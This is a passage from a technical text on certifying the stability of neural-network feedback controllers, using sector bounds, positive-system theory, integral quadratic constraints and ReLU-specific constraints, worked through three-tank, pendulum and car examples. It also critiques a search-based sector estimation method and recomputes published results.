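As δ increases, γ*(δ) falls continuously. The ratio π(y)/y is also continuous, so it takes every value between its infimum and supremum. The second equilibrium therefore appears as soon as γ*(δ) drops below s, or perhaps when the two are equal. The loop is stable until then. The critical level δ* must satisfy γ*(δ*) = s, and converting δ* back gives the tight upper slope.

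The three-neuron and two-neuron controllers have the same critical level and differ only in how their loops behave at that level. The three-neuron controller's ratio is exactly −0.2 for all y ≥ 2, so its loop has a ray of equilibria at the critical level. The two-neuron controller's ratio approaches −0.2 but never reaches it. At the critical level, its loop still converges from every nonnegative start, though without an exponential guarantee. The second equilibrium appears immediately above that level.

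This argument requires positivity. The loop with two springs could already oscillate with no perturbation and no second equilibrium, so a search on that loop would record a critical level of zero. Because the loop's transfer function is zero at frequency zero, step 4 would turn this level into an infinite slope.

### What failure looks like

*Stability of Nonnegative Lur'e Systems* (Bill, Guiver and colleagues, 2016) considers a stable positive plant with a nonnegative feedback f and compares f(y) with the line py, where p = 1/G(0). If the ratio f(y)/y stays below p for every positive y, the state converges to zero. If the ratio stays above p by a fixed amount, every nonzero state grows without limit. If f crosses the line at some y* and its steepness measured from that point satisfies a certain condition, every nonzero state converges to a second, nonzero equilibrium.

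The main application is population models, where zero means extinction and the second equilibrium, which a control engineer would count as a failure, means survival. In the Beverton–Holt model, for example, the feedback is f(y) = f1·y/(f2 + y) with positive constants f1 and f2. The ratio f(y)/y is largest near y = 0, where it approaches f1/f2, so the population survives if f1/f2 exceeds p and dies out otherwise.

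A controller that draws liquid out issues negative commands, which these results don't allow directly. Moving the lower slope γ1 into the plant fixes this. The plant matrix becomes Aδ + γ1BC, and the feedback becomes f(y) = π(y) − γ1·y, which is never negative. For the two-neuron controller with γ1 = −0.4, f is zero up to y = 1 and equals 0.2(y − 1) after that. The ratio f(y)/y approaches 0.2 as y grows, and the threshold p is γ*(δ) + 0.4.

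Three controllers with the same upper slope of −0.2 then fail in three different ways. At δ = 3, where γ* is −0.293, the loops behave as follows:

| Controller | Behaviour at δ = 3 |
| --- | --- |
| −0.2y | every nonzero start grows without limit |
| −0.2·ReLU(y) − 0.2·ReLU(y − 1) | every nonzero start settles at y ≈ 1.88 |
| −0.4·ReLU(y) + 0.2·ReLU(y − 1) | low starts drain, high starts grow |

The second controller is weakest at low levels. The tanks can't drain completely, and as they fill, the controller becomes strong enough to hold the level. The two-neuron controller, in the last row, is weakest at high levels. Its second equilibrium is at y ≈ 2.14, with tank contents of about 1.35, 0.63 and 1.11. The tanks drain if they start with half these amounts and fill without limit if they start with twice as much.

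All three loops lose global stability at the same δ, and the search only has to detect that loss. This is much easier in the first two loops, where any nonzero initial state is enough.

### The three tanks, step by step

The search starts at δ = 0.49, the level that the weight-product bound guarantees:

| δ | γ*(δ) | Loop with the two-neuron controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.49 | 0.6 | globally stable |
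| 1 | 0.467 | globally stable |
| 2 | 0.145 | globally stable |
| 2.5 | −0.056 | globally stable |
| 2.8 | −0.193 | globally stable |
| 2.82 | −0.203 | second equilibrium at y ≈ 64 |
| 2.9 | −0.243 | second equilibrium at y ≈ 4.7 |
| 3 | −0.293 | second equilibrium at y ≈ 2.1 |
| 3.2 | −0.401 | every nonzero start grows |

Each level of δ at which the loop remains stable lowers the upper bound on π(y)/y. For instance, global stability at δ = 2 means that the ratio never reaches 0.145. The loop does not lose stability at δ = 2.37, where the plant alone would, because the controller now stabilises the plant.

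The critical level is

δ* = (45 + 0.2 × 63.11)/(19 + 0.2 × 7.4) ≈ 2.81,

almost six times the level that the search started from. Converting it back gives

γ*(2.81) ≈ −8.46/42.29 = −0.2,

which is the tight upper slope.

Near this point, a change of 0.01 in δ changes the refined slope by about 0.005. If the tester stops too early, the upper slope comes out too high, which is harmless because it only makes the sector wider than necessary. Stopping too late can produce a sector that does not contain the network. For example, a tester who overlooks the equilibrium at y ≈ 64 and stops at δ = 3 would get an upper slope of −0.293, and the network would not lie in the resulting sector.

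### Which sign to take

The formula in step 4 contains a norm, so it can only return a positive number. At the critical level it gives 0.2, but the tight upper slope is −0.2. Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues leave the sign as ±, but it is determined by whether the plant is stable without the controller.

With one measurement and one command, the norm isn't needed. The slope is

γ*(δ) = −1/(C Aδ⁻¹ B).

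If Aδ is Hurwitz, then −Aδ⁻¹ has no negative entries and the slope is positive. A constant inflow then leads to constant, nonnegative levels in the tanks. When δ exceeds 2.37, the determinant of −Aδ is negative, and so is the slope. The perturbed plant gains liquid faster than it loses it, and only a controller that draws liquid out can hold a constant level.

Removing the controller at the critical level and checking the plant's eigenvalues gives the sign of the controller's upper slope. The slope is positive if the plant alone is still stable and negative if it is unstable. In the negative case, the closed loop has stayed stable past the level where the plant alone became unstable. A critical level of exactly 2.37 means an upper slope of zero, which is the best possible result for a tanh network when all measurements are allowed.

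Choosing the wrong sign can produce a false guarantee of stability. Suppose the loop with some other controller fails at δ = 1.85. The norm formula again gives 0.2, and this time the positive sign is correct. Taking −0.2 instead would guarantee stability up to δ = 2.81.

The symmetric sector [−0.2, 0.2] is also invalid, because the two-neuron controller has the ratio −0.4 for every y up to 1. The search provides no information about the lower slope, but the weight-product bound gives −0.6, which passes the Metzler check because it is above the limit of −1. The combined sector [−0.6, −0.2] is valid, and for the unperturbed tanks it guarantees the same decay rate as the tight sector.

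A negative upper slope also makes it possible to certify a loop whose plant is unstable on its own. At δ = 2.6 the tanks are unstable without control, so no symmetric sector can certify the loop. The refined sector certifies it easily, because the upper slope only has to be below −0.1.

### Where the refined slope is useful

The refined slope is useful because it extends the result to plants perturbed in other ways. If all nine entries of A rise together, for example, the slope −0.2 guarantees stability up to δ = 0.46 without a second search. For the perturbation used in the search, the slope adds nothing to what the tester has already found.

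If the tester ran that search, the loop would fail at 0.46 and the conversion would again return −0.2. Different choices of D and E change the critical level but not the slope, as long as the perturbation can make the loop fail before the Metzler check fails. The slope is the supremum of π(y)/y, which depends only on the network, so a tester who can query the network directly can look for it without the plant. The search is more useful when the controller is wired into its plant and the tester can run the loop but can't feed in their own measurements.

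With several measurements, one critical level can't determine all the slopes. Take the two leaking tanks from the first section, with A = [−2 1; 1 −2], one pump that fills tank 1, and a sensor on each tank. Suppose the perturbation again adds δ to the top-left entry. A controller u = g1·y1 + g2·y2 makes the perturbed loop singular when

2g1 + g2 = 3 − 2δ.

If the loop fails at δ = 1, the tester learns that 2g1 + g2 = 1. The slopes (g1, g2) could be, for example, (0.5, 0), (0.4, 0.2) or (0, 1). With Euclidean norms, step 4 returns 0.447, the length of the shortest pair that satisfies the equation, (0.4, 0.2). If the controller is really u = y2, its slope is 1, which is more than twice 0.447, so the refined bound would exclude the controller being tested.

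A nonlinear network is also harder to bound this way. Under this perturbation, the pump can hold the tanks at constant levels only if tank 1 contains twice as much as tank 2, so a second equilibrium depends only on the network's commands along the line y1 = 2y2. Perturbing tank 2 instead moves the equilibria to the line y1 = (2 − δ)·y2, so a tester can examine other combinations of measurements by changing the perturbation. But each search gives one condition on the network at one combination, and bounding the network everywhere again requires something like a grid.

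## What a finite search can and cannot establish

The argument that the search is exact uses the true critical level δ*, where the loop stops being stable from every nonnegative start, but a tester sees only a finite number of starts, each for a finite time. The 2025 proposal nevertheless describes the search as sound (the network always lies in the refined sector), complete (the search always finds the tight sector) and independent of the network's parameters. The search is sound and complete if the tester knows δ*. Observed runs can give only an upper bound on δ*, which yields a lower bound on the sector's upper slope, whereas soundness requires an upper bound on that slope.

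### Which way the error goes

If the tanks fail to drain at some perturbation δ, the tight upper slope must be at least γ*(δ), because the positive theorem guarantees draining for any smaller slope. A run in which the tanks drain proves nothing about untested starts, so the first observed failure comes at δ* or at a larger δ. Since γ*(δ) falls as δ rises, the refined slope is at most the tight slope, but a stability proof needs an upper bound on the tight slope.

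With the two-neuron controller at δ = 2.9, the second equilibrium is at y ≈ 4.7, with tank contents of about 2.90, 1.42 and 2.42. The tanks drain if they start with one unit each and fill without limit if they start with three units each. *Multi-Stability in Monotone Input/Output Systems* describes the general pattern for monotone systems, in which raising the starting state never lowers any later state. If such a system has an unstable equilibrium between two stable ones, it goes to the lower stable equilibrium when every entry of the starting state is below the unstable one, and to the upper stable equilibrium when every entry is above it. The tanks have no upper equilibrium, so their contents grow forever in the second case.

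When a start is higher in one tank and lower in another, the tanks may or may not fill without limit, and the measurement alone isn't enough to tell which. For example, starting with six units in tank 1 and none elsewhere gives a reading of 1.8, well below 4.7, but the tanks still fill without limit.

What the tester infers depends on how full the tanks were at the start:

| Starting content of each tank | First failure at δ | Inferred upper slope |
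| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 3.20 | −0.40 |
| 1 | 3.02 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 2.83 | −0.21 |
| every possible start | above 2.81 | −0.20 |

These figures assume that the tester waits as long as needed and raises δ in tiny steps. The tester in the first row would combine −0.40 with the weight-product lower slope and get the sector [−0.6, −0.4]. That sector passes both matrix checks at δ = 3, so the tester would seem to have proved global stability. But in the actual loop at δ = 3, two units in each tank are enough to make the tanks overflow.

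The step size causes a similar error. If the tester tries δ = 2.8 and then 2.9, with starts large enough to reveal every failure, the first level passes and the second fails. Converting 2.8 gives a valid upper slope of −0.193, but converting 2.9 gives −0.243, which is not valid. The tester should convert the last level that passed, but this is safe only if the loop was stable from every start at that level.

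### Slow runs and saturating controllers

Near the critical level, even a simulation from the right initial state may not show within a reasonable time whether the loop is stable. At δ = 2.8 the loop is globally stable, but if each tank starts with 100 units, about four fifths of the liquid remains after 20 time units. At δ = 2.82 the same initial state leads to unlimited growth, but after 20 time units the tanks hold about as much as they did at the beginning. The proposal's plots cover only 15 or 20 time units.

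A tester who mistakes slow draining for failure gets an upper slope that is too high, which is safe, but one who mistakes slow growth for slow draining gets an upper slope that is too low, which is unsafe.

There is a way to tell them apart without waiting, if the tester can observe the whole state. Choose positive weights v with vᵀ(Aδ + γ*(δ)BC) = 0 and let V = vᵀx. Substituting the loop's equation gives

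V' = vᵀB·(π(y) − γ*(δ)·y).

Because vᵀB is positive, V rises exactly when the ratio π(y)/y is above γ*(δ). For the tanks near the critical level, v is about (1, 0.62, 0.34). In the two runs above, V immediately starts rising at δ = 2.82 and falling at δ = 2.8. If V is higher at one moment than at an earlier one, the ratio must have exceeded γ*(δ) at some time in between, so a finite run is enough to prove a failure.

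The formula also shows that, at each moment, a run compares the command with γ*(δ)·y only at the current measurement. The run therefore provides no direct information about measurements that the loop doesn't visit.

This is a serious problem for controllers with bounded output, such as tanh networks, whose upper slope over all measurements can't be negative. For u = −0.4·tanh(y) on the tanks, the upper slope is 0 and the true critical level is 2.37, the same as without a controller. But the second equilibrium is at y ≈ 30 when δ = 2.4 and at y ≈ 7 when δ = 2.5. If all the starting points lie below the equilibrium at y = 5, a tester sees no failure before δ ≈ 2.55 and infers an upper slope of −0.08 at best. That bound is correct for measurements up to 5, but it doesn't hold globally.

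The network that Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues trained for an unstable two-state plant shows the same behaviour. Its training data came from trajectories that started near (2, 2), but the network leaves the admissible sector at y = 12.2, which creates a second equilibrium near (3.8, 8.4). Simulations started in the training region would all have converged, even with no perturbation and however many were run.

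### When a successful run is evidence

If the tester knows how steeply the command can fall, a run that drains can be used to prove something about other starting states. If the slope of π never drops below −1, the tank loop is monotone, because Aδ + π'(y)BC is then Metzler in every state. Drummond and colleagues point out that the sector condition alone doesn't guarantee a monotone loop. The controller with the narrow spike at y = 1.5 satisfies the sector condition but has a slope of about −2000 on one side of the spike.

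For each measurement y, let p(y) be the tank contents that give this reading and stay constant under the command γ*(δ)·y. If π(y) is at least γ*(δ)·y, then no tank loses liquid at p(y), because

Aδ·p(y) + Bπ(y) = B·(π(y) − γ*(δ)·y) ≥ 0.

In a monotone loop, if π(y) is at least γ*(δ)·y, a run that starts at or above p(y) stays at or above it, and its measurement never falls below y. Now suppose a run starts at p(5) and its measurement eventually falls to 0.5. For every y above 0.5 and up to 5, the run started at or above p(y) and its measurement later fell below y, so π(y) must be less than γ*(δ)·y.

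At δ = 2.85 this starting point is about (3.06, 1.52, 2.56), and the two-neuron controller brings the measurement down to 0.5 in about 25 time units. This single run proves an upper slope of −0.218 for that whole range. The tight value is −0.24, and the proven slope would approach it if the run were repeated at slightly higher δ.

Monotonicity also shortens the search. More perturbation never lowers the tank contents, so a start that fails at one perturbation level fails at every higher one. The tester can therefore halve the interval of possible levels after each run. For one start, nine runs are enough to find the first failure between 0.49 and 3.20 to within 0.01, while going up in steps of 0.01 could take about 270. For systems with two stable equilibria, *Properties of Isostables and Basins of Attraction of Monotone Systems* (2015) similarly shows that one can predict the direction in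 which the regions of attraction change with a parameter, under conditions that are mostly easy to check.

Queries can't establish the slope bound, so it must come from another source. For the two-neuron controller, the weight-product bound of 0.6 is sufficient, but a tester who has the weights can calculate a sector from them directly.

A simulation can also give the wrong result if its time step is too large. With the spiked controller and no perturbation, the measurement falls by more than 0.02 in 0.01 time units as it passes 1.5. The spike is 0.002 wide, so a simulation with a time step of 0.01 will usually jump over it and show the tanks draining, although the continuous loop would stop at the spike.

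### The published experiment

For the trained network on the three tanks, whose weight-product sector is [−0.91, 0.91], the proposal's radius formula predicted stability up to δ = 2.04. The simulated loop was still stable at δ = 2.24, 2.5 and 3, but failed at δ = 3.15. Converting 3.15 gave a refined slope of 0.25.

The plot of the network's output for random positive inputs shows that the output leaves the sector at this value. The proposal presents this as the point where the bound stops holding. Therefore, 0.25 can't serve as the refined bound, and converting the last passing level, 3, would have been better.

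The numbers don't follow from the printed matrices. As the Hurwitz check showed, the tanks overflow under u = 0.91y even without a perturbation, so the example doesn't meet the condition of its own theorem. The conversion doesn't match either. At δ = 3.15 it gives

γ* = (45 − 19 × 3.15)/(63.11 − 7.4 × 3.15) ≈ −0.37.

The sign is negative because the loop survived past 2.37. If the loop was really stable from every start at δ = 3, the network's ratio is below −0.29 everywhere. Such a network falls below the symmetric sector [−0.25, 0.25], so it wouldn't test the upper slope.

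Misprints in B or C alone can't explain the discrepancy. If some nonnegative B and C, with the printed A, made the loop stable at slope 0.91 with a radius of 2.04, they would also give a refined slope of at least 2.17 in magnitude at δ = 3.15, far from 0.25.

The proposal's other example has a plant with

A = [−5 5 1; 6 −7 1; 2 1 −5], B = [1; 1; 1], C = [1 1 1]

and the feedback f(y) = −1.5y + 0.01y³ + sin(2y), which is supposed to lie in the sector [−2, −0.48]. At the lower slope, three off-diagonal entries of A + BΣ1C (Σ1 is the proposal's symbol for the lower slope) are 1 − 2 = −1. The matrix is therefore not Metzler. The feedback also isn't in the stated sector. For small y, sin(2y) is close to 2y, so the ratio f(y)/y is close to 0.5. The plant needs a slope below −0.056, so the origin is unstable under the printed function. For y above about 12, the cubic term also makes the ratio too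 high.

| Quantity | Published | Recomputed from the printed data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tanks: radius for upper slope 0.91 | 2.04 | none, already unstable |
| Tanks: slope at δ = 3.15 | 0.25 | −0.37 |
| Other plant: radius for upper slope −0.48 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

These errors affect only the illustrations, which the theorem's proof doesn't use. The two-neuron controller on the same tanks can replace the first example, since its weight-product sector [−0.6, 0.6] passes both checks. For the second plant, any sector within [−1, −0.056) would pass. In their October 2025 follow-up, Montazeri and Siami calculate a local sector from the weights and biases instead of using the search.

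### Several measurements or commands

As the example with two sensors showed, one critical level and the norm computed from it can't determine several slopes. Even a linear controller with six measurements and three commands has 18 unknown slopes, so the tester would need at least 18 independent searches to determine them all.

A nonlinear network adds a further difficulty. Suppose the two leaking tanks from that example have the same pump and perturbation, but the controller is u = max(y1, y2). A ReLU network can compute this as ReLU(y1) + ReLU(y2 − y1) for nonnegative measurements. The lowest plane above this controller is y1 + y2, so its tight upper slopes are (1, 1).

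A linear controller with these slopes makes the loop singular at δ = 0, so the sector test cannot guarantee stability. But the actual loop is stable for every δ below 0.5, because the pump never runs at y1 + y2 unless one tank is empty. At δ = 0.5 the conversion formula returns 0.894, while the vector (1, 1) has length 1.41, so even a perfect search would return a bound that excludes the controller.

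Some controllers don't have a unique tight upper plane. For example, the controller u = min(y1, y2) lies below both y1 and y2, and neither plane is below the other everywhere. For this perturbation, using y2 as the upper bound guarantees stability up to δ = 1, which is the true limit, while using y1 guarantees it only up to 0.5. A different perturbation can make y1 the better bound.

### Search or query

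For a controller with one measurement, there is little reason to run the search in simulation. Simulating the loop requires feeding the simulated measurement into the network and reading the command, so a tester who can do this can also query the network directly. With 100 starts, nine levels per start and 2,000 time steps per run, the search needs 1.8 million evaluations of the network. The grid in the section on inputs and outputs needed 150 queries to find the upper slope between 0.5 and 2 to within about 0.01, and with a known Lipschitz constant its answer was a proven upper bound.

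Unlike direct queries, the search also depends on the plant model. Suppose the true top-left entry of A is −5.1 but the tester believes it is −5. The loop then fails at δ ≈ 2.91 instead of 2.81, and the conversion gives an upper slope of −0.25 when the controller's is −0.2. This 2 percent error in the entry makes the result unsafe even if the tester detects the failure perfectly.

On real hardware, the tester may not be able to disconnect the controller. But if the tester can record y and u while the loop runs, the recorded ratios already contain the information the search is meant to find. By the formula for V', V can rise only if the ratio exceeds γ*(δ) at some measurement, and the recording would include that measurement. This works without a plant model and without causing a failure. The search has an advantage only when the tester can see whether the plant settles but can't read the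 command.

In that case, the tester has to push a working plant until it no longer returns to its operating point. At δ = 3.2, the level eventually doubles about every three time units. Closer to the critical δ, growth is slower, but only starts far from normal operation reveal it. At δ = 2.82, the measurement has to be around 64, and real tanks may overflow before that. Pumps also have a maximum rate, so the physical command is bounded for large y even if the network's output isn't. Beyond δ = 2.37, a loop with a bounded command cannot be globally stable, whatever the network computes.

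A tester who can add a signal to the command can use a gentler perturbation, adding κy to the controller's output. This leaves the plant unchanged, and a switch can remove the added signal at once. The loop reaches its limit when κ plus the upper slope is 0.713, which for the two-neuron controller happens at κ ≈ 0.91. The added signal still makes the loop unstable, and an undetected failure still gives a slope estimate that is too low.

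### From a candidate slope to a certificate

The refined slope can serve as a candidate γ, but a sound method must then prove that π(y) ≤ γ·y throughout the operating range. Checking a given γ often takes much less computation than finding the tight value. If π has Lipschitz constant L, a single query at yi proves the bound wherever π(yi) + L·|y − yi| ≤ γ·y. The proven interval widens as the measured ratio π(yi)/yi falls further below γ.

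Suppose the candidate upper sector bound for the two-neuron controller is −0.1, with Lipschitz constant L = 0.6. The query at y = 0.875 returns −0.35, which proves the bound for y from 0.35 to 1.25. The query at y = 1.75 returns −0.55, which proves it from 1.0 to 2.28. Two queries therefore cover the range from 0.5 to 2, and −0.1 is low enough for the tanks at δ = 2.5, where they would overflow without a controller. For y closer to zero, the tester needs a separate argument, such as a bound on the second derivative.

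With access to the weights, the tester can also use CROWN. The offsets in CROWN's bounding lines don't prevent the tester from checking a candidate γ, because the upper line lies below γ·y throughout an interval between two positive measurements if it does so at both ends. If the check fails on a wide interval, the tester can split the interval and try again. If a query returns a ratio above γ, the candidate is wrong.

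The local sector calculation can also check a candidate, and Montazeri Hedesh and colleagues in effect used it this way with the slope −1.276. *Stability-Certified Imitation Learning for Boundary Control of Reaction–Diffusion PDEs* (2026) applies a similar calculation to plants whose state varies through space, but obtains a local sector for each neuron rather than for the whole network.

If there is only one plant to certify, its matrices already provide the best candidate, a slope just below the largest one that passes the Hurwitz check, so the search isn't needed to choose it. The search can still show when further work on the sound bound would be wasted, because an observed failure proves that no valid upper slope lies below the converted value. For the two-neuron controller, starts of ten units per tank give a lower limit of −0.21. The local sector calculation, with each ReLU bounded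 below by zero, proves an upper slope of −0.202 for measurements up to 100. The tight slope over all measurements can't be lower than −0.21, so extending the proof to larger measurements can't lower the certified slope.

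## What is gained by looking inside the network

So far, each stability proof has described the controller only by the two slopes of its sector. An engineer who knows the weights can keep them in the proof as exact linear maps and replace only the activation functions with sectors, one for each neuron, as Kretchmar did in 2000.

### A sector around each neuron

The two leaking tanks with the controller u = max(y1, y2) show how looking inside the network can help. With the pump on tank 1 and the perturbation δ in the top-left entry of A, the tight upper slopes (1, 1) give no stability guarantee, although the real loop is stable for every δ below 0.5.

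For nonnegative measurements the network is u = w1 + w2, with w1 = ReLU(v1), w2 = ReLU(v2), v1 = x1 and v2 = x2 − x1. Each ReLU lies in the sector [0, 1], so w1(v1 − w1) and w2(v2 − w2) are never negative. Take V = x1² + x2² and add these two products, with weights 1 and 2, to half its rate of change:

½V' + w1(v1 − w1) + 2w2(v2 − w2)
= −(w1 − x1)² − 2(w2 − (2x2 − x1)/4)² − ⅜(x1 − 2x2)² − (½ − δ)x1².

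For δ < 0.5 the right side is negative unless the tanks are empty. Since the added products are nonnegative, V' is also negative, and the loop is stable up to the true limit. The proof works because it uses the fact that the second neuron's input is the difference between the two tanks, which the slopes (1, 1) don't capture.

Here the function V and the weights 1 and 2 can be found by hand. For larger networks a semidefinite program searches for them.

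### From neuron sectors to a region of attraction

Yin and colleagues turned this idea into a general method for plants in discrete time, x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with the whole state measured. With the equilibrium at the origin and no biases, the steps are:

1. Choose a limit v̄i for the input of each neuron in the first layer, and pass the resulting intervals through the network to bound the inputs of all later neurons.
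2. Compute a local sector [αi, βi] for each neuron on its interval.
3. Search for a positive definite matrix P and nonnegative multipliers λi such that, with V(x) = xᵀPx,

   V(Ax + Bu) − V(x) + Σ λi·(wi − αi·vi)(βi·vi − wi) < 0

   for all x and w that are not both zero. The weights express u and every vi as linear functions of x and w, so this is a linear matrix inequality in P and λ.
4. Require Wi·P⁻¹·Wiᵀ ≤ v̄i² for each row Wi of the first weight matrix. This keeps the ellipsoid xᵀPx ≤ 1 inside the range where the local sectors hold.

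If the program finds P and λ, V decreases throughout the ellipsoid, so every trajectory that starts there converges to the origin. The program minimises the trace of P to make the ellipsoid large.

A small v̄ gives narrow sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small region, while a large v̄ can widen the sectors until no P exists. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values and keeping the one that gives the largest ellipsoid.

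### Integral quadratic constraints

A real plant also contains parts that no matrix A describes, such as a slow actuator. Yin and colleagues put such a part in a separate block Δ, which receives a signal p from the plant and returns a signal q. They then describe Δ by an integral quadratic constraint (IQC), a bound on a running total. If Δ never amplifies a signal by more than 0.1, for example, then

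Σ (0.01·p(k)² − q(k)²) ≥ 0, summed from k = 0 to any N.

The total cannot be negative, although a single term can be, because Δ may respond late to an earlier input. Summing the Lyapunov inequality over time and adding this total gives the same conclusion as before, now for every Δ that satisfies the constraint. To account for delays and other effects, a filter first combines present and past values of p and q.

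An IQC can also describe a neuron more closely than its sector does. A sector allows the ratio w/v to change from one moment to the next even if the input v stays the same, which no fixed activation function does. For a slope between 0 and 1, the "off-by-one" IQC that Yin and colleagues use amounts to

Σ w(k)·[g(k) − g(k−1)] ≥ 0, with g(k) = v(k) − w(k) and g(−1) = 0.

Suppose an element received the constant input 1 and alternated between the outputs 1 and 0.5. Both outputs lie in the sector [0, 1], but the sum in the IQC would fall by 0.25 every two steps, so the IQC excludes this element. Similarly, the Popov criterion improves on the circle criterion by using the fact that the nonlinearity doesn't change with time.

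### The pendulum and the car

Yin and colleagues tested the method on two controllers trained by reinforcement learning, each with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The first balances a pendulum of 0.15 kg and 0.5 m with a motor limited to 0.7 newton-metres. They kept the sine in the equations by treating the gap θ − sin θ as the block Δ. For tilts up to 0.73 radians (42 degrees), this gap lies in the sector [0, 0.087]. The program found an ellipse of starting states from which the pendulum returns to upright.

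The analysis limits the first-layer inputs to between −0.1 and 0.1. In this range tanh(v)/v is at least 0.9967, so the first layer is almost linear throughout the certified region. The motor could hold the pendulum still at tilts of up to roughly 70 degrees, so the limits on tilt and neuron inputs exclude many states in which the motor could still hold it.

The second controller steers a car at 28 metres per second. The plant's four states are the distance from the lane edge, the heading angle and their rates of change. The steering angle saturates at 30 degrees, and an unknown linear block adds an error of up to 10 percent to the steering command. This time the first-layer inputs may reach 0.6, where tanh(v)/v falls to 0.90.

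| | Neuron sectors only | With off-by-one IQC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trace of P (plant states) | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Determinant of the inverse of P | 3.2 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁶ |
| Largest first-layer limit that works | 0.67 | 1.4 |

The volume of an ellipsoid is proportional to the square root of the determinant, not to the determinant itself as Yin and colleagues state, so the IQC enlarges the region by a factor of about 1.85, not 3.4. This is still a useful gain, but the IQC adds one state to the Lyapunov function for each of the 64 neurons. P grows from 10 unknown entries to 2,346, not counting the states for the steering error.

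### Constraints made for ReLU

Putting a sector around each neuron can also give a worse result than putting one around the whole network. The two neurons with output weights 5 and −5 cancel, so the command is always zero. But if each neuron may output anything between 0 and y, the proof has to cover u = 5y, and the three tanks overflow under that feedback. The tight sector of the whole network is [0, 0], which easily passes the stability test.

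A constraint that links the two neurons solves this. For any activation function with slopes between 0 and 1,

(wi − wj)·[(vi − vj) − (wi − wj)] ≥ 0.

If two neurons have the same input, this becomes −(wi − wj)² ≥ 0, which forces their outputs to be equal.

ReLU satisfies more constraints than a general activation function. Its output w is never negative and never below its input v, and w(w − v) is exactly zero, so the multiplier λ for this constraint can have either sign. Multiplying nonnegative quantities from different neurons gives further constraints, such as wi(wj − vj) ≥ 0. *Strengthened Circle and Popov Criteria for the stability analysis of feedback systems* (Richardson, Turner and Gunn, 2023) uses properties of this kind to strengthen both classical criteria. ReLU(v) is also the average of v and |v|, so results about absolute values carry over to it. *Analysis of Lurie systems with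 magnitude nonlinearities* (Richardson, Gunn and Turner, 2026) develops this connection.

*A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations* (2024) characterises every quadratic constraint that a layer of n ReLUs satisfies. Each neuron is either on or off, so the layer has 2ⁿ patterns, and within each pattern the outputs are linear in the inputs. A constraint is valid if, for every pattern, its quadratic form is nonnegative for all inputs with the matching signs. This gives one condition per pattern, or 1,024 for 10 neurons and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for 64, so analyses of larger networks need to use a subset of the constraints.

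Even the complete set of quadratic constraints doesn't distinguish ReLU from the flipped function min(0, v), because a quadratic form keeps its value when all its variables change sign. For a single neuron, the constraints therefore allow w = v or w = 0 at any moment, whatever the sign of v. With a quadratic V, they prove no more than the sector [0, 1] does.

Further progress requires constraints that link different times. *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2025) derives such constraints for a single ReLU. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026) extends them to many ReLUs and obtains less conservative certificates than methods that use only slope limits.

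In a ReLU loop without biases, doubling the starting state doubles the whole motion, so a loop that converges from all small starts also converges from all large ones. *Strengthened Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Lurie Systems Involving ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that if the origin is the only equilibrium of such a loop, it is either globally stable or unstable, so a local sector can't help. Biases change this. In the two-neuron controller at δ = 3, the state drains from low starts and grows from high ones.

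Global certificates are still possible with biases. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) studies networks whose hidden outputs η solve an equation, η = φ(Wη + Uy + b), instead of being computed layer by layer. If the largest eigenvalue of |W| is below 1 and a matrix inequality has a solution, the equilibrium is globally exponentially stable. The biases determine where the equilibrium is but do not appear in the inequality. A feedforward network always meets the eigenvalue condition because its W has no loops, which makes the largest eigenvalue of |W| zero.

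When any of these inequalities has no solution, the loop may still be stable. Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues state this limitation for their own test, which uses products of the ReLU inequalities (*Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, 2024). Gramlich and Pauli aim to remove the conservatism with quadratic constraints and matrix inequalities (*Non-conservative Stability Analysis of Linear Systems in Feedback with ReLU Neural Networks*, a talk on the programme of a Prague meeting in April 2026). The undecidability result of Blondel and colleagues implies that no test can be exact for every ReLU controller with biases and also always finish. A non-conservative test must therefore cover a narrower class of loops or have no upper limit on its computing time.

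### When the plant is uncertain or unknown

For many plants, engineers know each parameter only within an interval. Zhang and Xu (2025), in *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties*, extend Yin and colleagues' method to this case. They rewrite the original inequality, which has quadratic terms in A and B, so that both appear linearly. If one P and one set of multipliers satisfy the rewritten inequality at every corner of the intervals, they also satisfy it everywhere in between.

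The difficulty is the number of corners, which can reach 2 to the power n(n + m) for n states and m commands. Even with B known exactly, uncertainty in all nine entries of the three tanks' A gives 512 inequalities, whereas the positive theorem needs two matrix checks. Zhang and Xu therefore replace the corners with a single bound on the total effect of the uncertainty. They give three versions of this test and prove that they always succeed or fail together, so the fastest is enough when the only question is stability.

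The comparison used a chain of carts joined by springs and dampers, with every stiffness and damping coefficient uncertain by 5 percent. The controllers were trained to imitate model predictive control, which computes each command by solving an optimisation problem. They had two layers of 8 tanh neurons for one or two carts, and two layers of 16 for three or four.

| Carts | States | All corners | Fastest single-bound test |
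| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s |
| 2 | 4 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s |
| 3 | 6 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s |
| 4 | 8 | unfinished after 3 hours | 0.320 s |

The faster test loses very little. With three carts it certifies a region of volume 2,036, compared with 2,051 for the corner method.

Zhang and Xu also tested Yin and colleagues' pendulum controller, with the pendulum's length uncertain by 1 centimetre either way. The fastest test took 0.537 seconds and gave a region of 1.560, compared with 2.991 seconds and 1.561 for the corner method. These regions aren't comparable with Yin and colleagues' ellipse, because Zhang and Xu replaced the sine with a straight line and used a friction coefficient of 0.05 instead of 0.5.

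Sector methods can treat the controller as unknown and the plant as known. In *Data-driven Stability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Coulson and Xu (2026) instead analyze a known network controlling an unknown linear plant. This case arises when engineers train a controller in simulation and install it on a machine they have no accurate model of. The engineers record states and commands for n + m steps and substitute matrices of these data for A and B in the inequality. The inequality has n rows plus one per neuron, the same size as with a known plant.

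For the pendulum, three recorded steps, or 0.06 seconds of motion, are enough. With exact data, the certified region has a volume of 1.76. With noisy data, the proof has to cover every plant that could have produced the recording, and the matrix gains 2n rows. The volume then falls to 1.42, even though the assumed noise is at most about 0.0007 in any step.

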